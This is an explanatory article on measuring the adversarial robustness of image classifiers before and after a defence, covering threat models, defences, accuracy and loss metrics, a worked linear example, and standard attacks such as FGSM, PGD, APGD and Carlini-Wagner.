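# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of classifiers before and after a defence

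## What is an adversarial attack on a classifier, and what counts as a defence?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a deep neural network, that names what a picture shows. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. In a standard illustration from University of Maryland, Baltimore County teaching slides, a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After someone adds a specially computed noise pattern, multiplied by 0.005, the network labels the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence, although a person still sees the same pig.

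An adversarial attack is a procedure that produces an input meant to make a classifier answer incorrectly. A defence is any change to the classifier, or to the steps before or after it, meant to keep its answers correct under attack.

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, dates their use against linear spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered them in deep networks and coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture to a class they had chosen, and found a barely visible one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while chosen changes roughly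 a sixteenth as large made it wrong on every digit. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, a property researchers call transfer.

### From pixels to a loss

A picture enters a network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel if it is in colour (red, green and blue). From these the network computes, layer by layer, one score for each class it can name. The scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

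$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the logit of class k. Suppose a classifier has only the classes pig, airliner and dog, and gives them the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a pig. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier did. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. For the pig above, the loss is about 0.41. If an attacker swaps the first two logits, the probability of the true class falls to 0.24 and the loss rises to about 1.41.

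Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's internal weights. As the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explain, an attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the picture. If an entry in the gradient is positive, slightly increasing that number raises the loss, and if it is negative, slightly decreasing the number does. The size of the entry shows how fast the loss responds. An attacker who has the gradient can therefore change thousands of numbers at once, each in the direction that raises the loss.

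A linear model shows why tiny changes to an input can be enough. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, by matching the direction of each change to the sign of the weight. A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so if every weight has size 0.05 and every change has size 0.03, the score shifts by about 4.6. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically shift it by less than 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly close to a given input, and one hypothesis is that their adversarial examples arise in the same way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that people had often seen the problem as a flaw of deep networks in particular, even though linear classifiers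 share it.

### The rules of the attack

An attacker with no limits could replace a photo of a pig with one of an airliner, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. A test therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. This reason applies even to researchers with no interest in security.

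What the attacker may do usually takes the form of a limit on the size of the change. Write x for the original picture and δ for what the attacker adds to it. Two measures of the size of δ dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures, so an attacker working within an ℓ2 limit can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size that the threat model allows.

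The most common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these values to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. Some papers keep the original scale and write ε = 8 for the same budget. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

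A budget makes sense only if no change within it alters the true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can already turn any image uniform grey, and a classifier can then only guess the label. The attack used to measure the 70% must therefore have been weak.

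Norm limits describe real attackers poorly. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which attackers evaded detection by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients. Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-based threat model is highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. However, a good score within an ℓ∞ budget does not show that a classifier can withstand cropping or blurring. Pixel norms hardly apply to some kinds of data, because an altered text must keep its meaning, altered malware must still do its damage, and the columns of a table have different units and often depend on one another.

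An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the classifier must output one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, and sometimes they are the only ones of interest. For example, the maker of a malware filter worries much more about malicious programs being classified as harmless than about the reverse.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and knows how the defence works. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box", such as when an attacker knows the architecture but lacks the weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but evaluators assume it anyway. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even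 when everything about it is public except a small, replaceable key. A defence that holds against white-box attackers should also hold against attackers who know less.

### The kinds of defence

**Adversarial training** changes how the network learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

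The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible for a picture x with true label y. The outer part is training, which chooses the weights θ that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the data D. In practice the trainer attacks each picture in a batch using the network's current weights, updates the weights on the attacked pictures with their correct labels, and repeats with the next batch. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and stays within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final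 losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient methods rarely miss a much higher loss, but it does not rule out a rare worse case that they do not reach.

**Purification** cleans the input before the network classifies it and leaves the network unchanged. This can be as simple as JPEG compression or a smoothing filter. *Fragile by Design* (2025) singles out DiffPure as the prominent recent method. DiffPure adds some noise to the input, then uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove that noise and, ideally, the attacker's as well. Purification needs no retraining and works with any classifier, so it appeals to people who already have a model in use.

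**Detection** means trying to recognise altered inputs and refuse them. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested a detector built on a generative model that estimates how probable a picture is. It caught 99.7% of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of normal pictures. They then attacked again, seeking changes that fooled the classifier and that the generative model rated as probable, and the detector caught none. NIST cites later work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

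**Training for provable guarantees** aims to prove mathematically, for a given input, that no change within the budget alters the classifier's correct answer. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) names two common methods: randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each layer can produce. A single counterexample inside the guaranteed region refutes such a guarantee, but it would not refute a claim of, say, 50% accuracy under attack, which already allows for failures.

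These approaches have an uneven record. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty published, peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. NIST lists adversarial training and randomized smoothing among the few classes that have proved resilient. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) largely agrees, but adds that adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another and that smoothing's guarantees usually cover only very small changes.

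### Comparing a model before and after

Three collections of labelled pictures supply most of the figures in this field.

- CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of 32×32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100 holds pictures of the same size in 100 classes.
- ImageNet, in the version that most papers use, holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

To find out what a defence changes, an evaluator needs two classifiers that are identical except that one has the defence. The evaluator tests both on the same images under the same threat model, and runs the attack separately on each so that the adversarial examples are computed against the model being tested. For the defended model, this means attacking the whole system, with any filter or detector in place.

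Computing adversarial examples once, against the undefended model, and testing both the undefended and defended models on them takes less computation than attacking each model separately. Several early papers on defences did this, and the resulting figures can be badly wrong. Transfer between models is too erratic to rely on. When Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial digits between six small networks, the share that fooled a second network ran from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. A defence that only changes which inputs fool the network will look strong against examples computed for the undefended model.

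Uesato and colleagues showed how large the error can be, using a purification network that had won a 2017 competition on adversarial defences. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, the defended model classified 75% of pictures correctly when the adversarial examples were generated against the undefended model. Because the purifier and the classifier together form one differentiable network, the researchers then ran PGD on the whole network, and accuracy fell to 0%. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy fell from 15% to 0% when they attacked the compression as part of the system.

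The shortcut also makes defences that do work look stronger than they are. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 86.0% when the examples came from an undefended copy and 50.0% when the attack ran on the network itself.

Transferred examples are still useful as a minimum test. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) argues that any real defence must stop them, since otherwise an attacker could create adversarial examples on a model that is easy to attack and use them against the harder one. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a defence works.

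Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) includes a small before-and-after test of a detection scheme. The attacker had no access to the target model and built a stand-in from separate training data. Against the undefended model, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average ℓ2 change of 5.1. The researchers then added the defence to both the target and the stand-in and computed new examples, which also succeeded 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3. The defence's only effect was to force the attacker to make changes 4% larger.

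Evaluators can also use an undefended model to check the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise attacking a similar model without the defence to confirm that the attack succeeds there. If it fails on the undefended model too, the attack is probably faulty, and a high score for the defended model is not evidence of robustness.

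## How are adversarial accuracy, error and loss calculated?

Take a test set of n pictures, x₁ to xₙ, with true labels y₁ to yₙ. Write f(x) for the class that the classifier predicts, and let **1**[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier gets right:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

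Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, has a minimum inside the sum:

$$A_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]$$

The minimum is 1 only if the classifier labels the picture correctly under every change δ within the budget. If any such change causes a wrong label, the minimum is 0 and the picture counts as an error. Adversarial error is 1 − A_adv(ε).

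Adversarial loss is the average of the highest loss, usually cross-entropy, that the attacker can cause on each picture:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

Leaving an image unchanged is always within the budget, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. Adversarial accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

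Attack success rate has a different denominator. It is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns into errors:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly without an attack, and 60 of them correctly under attack. Its adversarial accuracy is 60% and its adversarial error is 40%. The attack success rate is 25%, because the attack succeeded on 20 of the 80 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

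A model's attack success rate can improve even when its clean and adversarial accuracy both get worse. Jung and Szyller trained two networks with MART, a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on pictures the network gets wrong, and deliberately changed 5% of the training labels for one of them. That network had lower clean accuracy (78.79% against 81.91%) and adversarial accuracy (52.06% against 52.99%), but its attack success rate was also lower (33.93% against 35.31%) because it made fewer correct predictions for the attack to overturn.

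### The same names for different quantities

Papers and software define these terms differently. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers call an altered picture adversarial only if the classifier labelled the original correctly, while others accept any picture whose predicted class changes. In the HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, "robust" performance covers all samples, while "adversarial" performance covers only those the model initially classified correctly. Holistic AI's *Metrics* also calculates "adversarial accuracy" as a share of the initially correct predictions, so it equals one minus the attack success rate.

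A four-input example in Holistic AI's source code shows how much adversarial accuracy can vary with the definition. The true labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. The model predicts 1, 0, 0, 1 before the attack and 0, 0, 1, 1 after it. Three predictions were right before the attack and two of those stayed right, so the library returns 67%. Comparing the attacked predictions with the labels gives 75%, because the attack corrected the third prediction. The definition used here gives 50%, since only two of the four inputs are classified correctly both before and after. When the user supplies no true labels, the same function returns the share of predictions that did not change, which counts unchanged wrong predictions as successes.

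The formula for attack success rate helps readers work out which definitions a table uses. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, Jung and Szyller report 84.22% clean accuracy, 49.43% adversarial accuracy and a 41.31% attack success rate, which fit the formula exactly. For randomized smoothing, they report accuracies of 74.41% and 66.07%, which imply an attack success rate of 11.2%, but the table gives 7.45%, so the columns must use different attacks, images or definitions.

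### Why an attack gives only a bound

Since the exact minimum and maximum are out of reach for a deep network, evaluators run an attack, which returns one change, δ_A, for each picture. For any attack that stays within the budget,

$$\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta_A)=y] \;\ge\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)=y] \qquad\quad L(x+\delta_A,y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y)$$

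Both inequalities still hold after averaging. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for those pictures, and measured adversarial loss, adversarial error and attack success rate are lower bounds.

Uesato and colleagues note that the average loss on unaltered test pictures is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, and gets more precise as the test set grows. A weak attack, however, always underestimates the adversarial loss, and a larger test set does not reduce this bias. They call the gap between true and measured adversarial loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This gap can be very large. PixelDefend, a defence built on a generative model, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under the original kind of evaluation, but less than 10% under their stronger attack.

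Evaluators can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack makes the classifier mislabel pictures 1 to 40 out of 100, and another makes it mislabel pictures 21 to 60. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but 40% when the two are combined. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks picture by picture in this way, instead of reporting the average accuracy under the most successful attack.

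The accuracies measured under attack before and after a defence are both upper bounds on the true adversarial accuracies, so the difference between them is not, in general, a bound on the true gain from the defence. But attacks usually reduce an undefended model's accuracy to 0%, which is exact because accuracy cannot go lower. The measured gain is then an upper bound on the true gain.

### A worked example

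For a linear classifier with two classes, we can find the worst case exactly. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and each input has five features. The first feature is strong and equals y on 95% of inputs and −y on the other 5%, the "reversed" inputs. The other four are weak and always equal 0.1y. The attacker may change each feature by up to ε = 0.2, but the label stays the same.

The classifier predicts the sign of its score, w·x. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is right. As with any linear model, the attacker can shift the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the worst-case margin is

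$$y(w\cdot x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1, \qquad \|w\|_1=\textstyle\sum_j |w_j|$$

The undefended model has weights (1, 3, 3, 3, 3). On an ordinary input, the strong feature contributes 1 to the margin and the weak ones contribute 4 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.2, for a total of 2.2. On a reversed input, the margin is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. Both are positive, so clean accuracy is 100%. The absolute weights add up to 13, so the attacker can lower any margin by 0.2 × 13 = 2.6. The margins fall to −0.4 and −2.4, so adversarial accuracy is 0%.

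The defended model has weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the weak features do not affect its predictions. Its margins are 1 on ordinary inputs and −1 on reversed ones, so clean accuracy is 95%. The attacker can lower each margin by only 0.2, to 0.8 and −1.2. This changes no predictions, so adversarial accuracy is also 95%.

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss becomes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. It always rises as the margin falls, so the change that minimises the margin also maximises the loss. The four averages are:

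- undefended, clean: 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 0.598 ≈ 0.13
- undefended, attacked: 0.95 × 0.913 + 0.05 × 2.487 ≈ 0.99
- defended, clean: 0.95 × 0.313 + 0.05 × 1.313 ≈ 0.36
- defended, attacked: 0.95 × 0.371 + 0.05 × 1.463 ≈ 0.43

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 0% | 95% |
| Adversarial error | 100% | 5% |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 0% |
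| Clean loss | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.99 | 0.43 |

The undefended model has higher accuracy and lower loss than the defended model on unaltered inputs, but lower accuracy and higher loss under attack. The weak features that correct its mistakes on reversed inputs also give the attacker 2.4 of the 2.6 units of margin.

### Natural error and boundary error

The defended model's 5% adversarial error is of a different kind from the undefended model's 100%. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split adversarial error into two parts:

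$$E_{\text{adv}} = E_{\text{nat}} + E_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its prediction changes. Every input misclassified under attack falls into exactly one of these groups. In the worked example, the undefended model has no natural error and 100% boundary error, while the defended model has 5% natural error and no boundary error. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 12.7% natural error and at least 37.3% boundary error.

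Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates from one interval of width ε to the next. A classifier that labels every input correctly has no natural error, but its adversarial error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, and its adversarial error is also 50% because no attack can change its prediction.

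This proves that a conflict is possible, but in a setting where a change of size ε can reach inputs with a different correct label, which a sensible budget is supposed to rule out. The linear example has the same weakness. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an ordinary positive input, the result is identical to a negative input whose weak features have been reversed, and no classifier could label both correctly. Neither example shows whether the conflict is unavoidable for photographs at ε = 8/255.

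Zhang and colleagues turned the split between natural and boundary error into a training method, TRADES. It minimises the loss on unaltered pictures plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on a picture and on its attacked version. The weight on the penalty sets how much natural error to accept in exchange for less boundary error. Both terms are smooth substitutes for counts of mistakes, which gradient descent can't minimise directly because they change in jumps.

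### When loss and error disagree

Nearly all training and most attacks optimise a loss of this kind, while evaluations mostly report accuracy. When a classifier misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2. True adversarial error is therefore at most true adversarial loss divided by ln 2. This bound is loose. For the defended model above, it gives 61%, while the actual error is 5%.

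One reason for the slack is that the loss depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, with or without an attack, but makes the probabilities more or less extreme. In the worked example, dividing the undefended model's weights by 10 and multiplying the defended model's weights by 20 leaves their adversarial accuracies at 0% and 95%, but changes their adversarial losses to 0.72 and 1.20. The model that fails on every input now has the lower loss.

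The scale of the logits can also distort measured accuracy, because many attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 model whose logits were so large that the cross-entropy gradient was rounded to zero for almost every input value. PGD was largely ineffective against this model. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

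Another problem is that, with three or more classes, the change that causes the highest loss need not cause an error. Suppose one allowed change gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The cross-entropy loss is 0.92 and the prediction is still right. Another change gives the true class 0.48 and a single wrong class 0.52. The loss is lower, at 0.73, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that perfectly maximised cross-entropy would choose the first change over the second and so fail to cause an error.

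*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues theoretically that common attacks overestimate robustness because of this mismatch. Croce and Hein's measurements are consistent with that argument. They ran a version of PGD on dozens of defended models, first with cross-entropy and then with a margin loss. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Average adversarial accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

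Loss can also keep changing after the error has stopped changing. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the classifier was already getting the picture wrong. A few pictures like this can make up most of the average loss.

Training loss is an even less reliable guide to error on new pictures. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 long past the usual stopping point. The adversarial loss on the training pictures kept falling, but adversarial error on test pictures reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then rose to 51.4%. They named this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, adversarial error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%.

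Splitting the CIFAR-10 error into natural and boundary error shows that the damage was in the boundary error, which rose from 29.3% to 38.0%. Natural error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so measuring only clean accuracy would have missed the damage.

Robust overfitting can distort comparisons between defences. Rice and colleagues took the network and attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES, and stopped plain adversarial training where test error under attack was lowest. Adversarial error was 42.3%, against the 43.4% reported for TRADES, so the newer method's apparent advantage came from when its training had stopped. Choosing the stopping point by test error is a form of cheating, but images held out from training worked almost as well. With a smaller network, using 1,000 of them to choose the point gave 46.9% error, compared with 46.7% at the best point on the test set.

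*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that robust overfitting is much milder at ε = 2/255 than at larger budgets. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows the test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best point in training but not at the end. The final network still classifies most of these images correctly when they are unaltered, but its accuracy on them drops to nearly zero at the full attack budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* attributes robust overfitting to the use of a surrogate loss, and reports that it disappears when training targets classification error more directly.

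### Loss and failure during an attack

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, compared loss and error step by step during attacks. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and three copies of a small network. One was undefended, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Their accuracies under 20 steps of PGD, counting the worst of three random starts, were:

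| Model | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each model, Durgule then took 3,000 pictures that the model initially classified correctly and recorded the loss after every step of a single PGD run. The undefended model's loss rose sharply. The average losses of the two defended models followed nearly the same path and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Steps to failure, the number of steps before the prediction first becomes wrong, separated the models better. The undefended model mostly failed at the first step, the model trained at ε = 0.1 failed at steps scattered over the run, and the model trained at ε = 0.2 classified many pictures correctly through all 20 steps.

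Durgule concludes that average loss is a poor guide to robustness, since the two defended models have similar losses but adversarial accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1, while those accuracies come from attacks at a larger budget. At ε = 0.1, the models' accuracies differ by only about two points, so similar losses are unsurprising. The difference in steps to failure is also hard to interpret, because most pictures never fail on either model at this budget. Dividing adversarial by clean accuracy shows that about 85% and 89% of initially correct predictions remain correct. The study does show that loss at one budget cannot predict accuracy at a larger one, but neither could accuracy at the smaller budget.

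### Accuracy at every budget

Plotting adversarial accuracy against ε shows differences between models that a test at a single ε can miss. Durgule's defended models, for example, look nearly equal if they are tested only at ε = 0.1. The curve starts at clean accuracy, where ε = 0, and can only fall or stay level as ε increases, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero.

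The curve contains the same information as the smallest successful perturbation for each picture:

$$r(x,y) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\ne y\}$$

Let r be the size of the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier wrong, with r = 0 if the classifier is wrong on the unchanged picture. Adversarial accuracy at a budget ε is the share of pictures for which r is greater than ε. Some attacks search directly for the smallest change. Running such an attack once on each picture gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε, because the evaluator can sort the distances and count how many exceed each budget. An attack that maximises loss within a fixed budget must run again for each value of ε, or search for each picture's threshold. Since an attack can miss the smallest change, each measured distance is an upper bound on the true one.

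In the worked example, r is the clean margin divided by ‖w‖₁ whenever the clean prediction is correct. For the undefended model, this is 0.2/13 ≈ 0.015 on reversed inputs and 2.2/13 ≈ 0.169 on ordinary ones. Its accuracy is 100% up to ε = 0.015, then 95% up to 0.169, then zero. The defended model stays at 95% until ε = 1, so it is less accurate than the undefended model below 0.015, equally accurate between 0.015 and 0.169, and far more accurate between 0.169 and 1. Results at a single value of ε could support any of these three conclusions, depending on the value chosen.

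Some papers summarise the curve by the average of r, which equals the area under the curve. The averages here are 0.16 for the undefended model and 0.95 for the defended one. Calculating the average requires a distance for every picture, but a budget-limited attack fails on some pictures and gives no distance for them. The median can be calculated with distances for only half the pictures.

Software libraries also define "empirical robustness" differently. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox defines it as the smallest perturbation an attacker must introduce. Holistic AI defines it as the size of the change divided by the size of the input, averaged only over inputs whose prediction changed. Its documentation treats higher values as better, but a model whose predictions never change under attack scores 0.

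## Which attacks are strong enough to measure with?

Measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so when two attacks give different figures for the same model, the lower one is closer to that value. Researchers developed several of today's standard attacks after finding models on which an older attack gave a figure that was far too high.

### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes the input gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

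$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so FGSM ignores the size of each entry. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In the paper's test, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had 1.6% error, which FGSM raised to 99% at ε = 0.25.

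A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so one long step can miss the point where the loss is highest. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel gets brighter, peaks at half the budget and then falls. FGSM steps past the peak to the edge of the budget, where the loss may be no higher than at the start.

A network can also learn to resist FGSM without resisting other attacks. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", training a network on FGSM examples cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way with a large perturbation budget overfit to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and have no robustness to PGD.

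### Many steps: PGD

PGD replaces the single long step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest allowed picture. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the range 0 to 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

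PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, so evaluators can run it from several of these and count a picture as an error if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues measured how much the number of steps and restarts matters on two adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
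|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

On MNIST, adversarial error is 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% under the strongest PGD, so FGSM misses more than half of the errors.

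Step size also affects an attack's strength. The CIFAR-10 attack used steps of 2/255, so seven steps can move a colour value by at most 14 levels, but the allowed range is 16 levels wide. If the worst case lies at one edge, about one value in eight starts too far away to reach it. Twenty steps remove this limit, which may explain part of the drop from 50.0% to 45.8%. Steps that are too long make the attack jump back and forth over a peak. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) note in *WITCHcraft* that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to step size, and propose choosing the step size at random.

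Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps. Very small step sizes delayed this but did not give better results. A large number of steps is therefore poor evidence that an attack is strong.

Auto-PGD (APGD) is an alternative that adjusts the step size during the attack, so the evaluator chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it continues from the best picture found so far. Each step also carries over a quarter of the previous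 move, a technique known as momentum.

### What the attack should maximise

Even a well-tuned search can fail if it follows the wrong quantity. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

where z_i is the logit of class i, p_i is its probability and y is the true class. When the model is almost certain of the true class, the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero, so the whole gradient is too.

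Defensive distillation, an early defence, relied on this effect, apparently by accident. It trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, dividing the logits by a constant such as 100 during training but not afterwards. The network compensates by learning to produce logits about 100 times larger. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 without the defence and 482 with it. The probabilities of the wrong classes were often so small that the computer rounded them, and the gradient, to zero.

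Carlini and Wagner, who wrote that paper, built an attack on the logits instead. To make the model output a target class t, it minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\;0\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until t has the highest logit, and then becomes zero. A search over values of c finds the smallest one for which the attack works. Earlier attacks found no adversarial examples on the distilled networks, but this one succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the defence raised the average ℓ2 change needed for randomly chosen targets only from 1.76 to 2.2.

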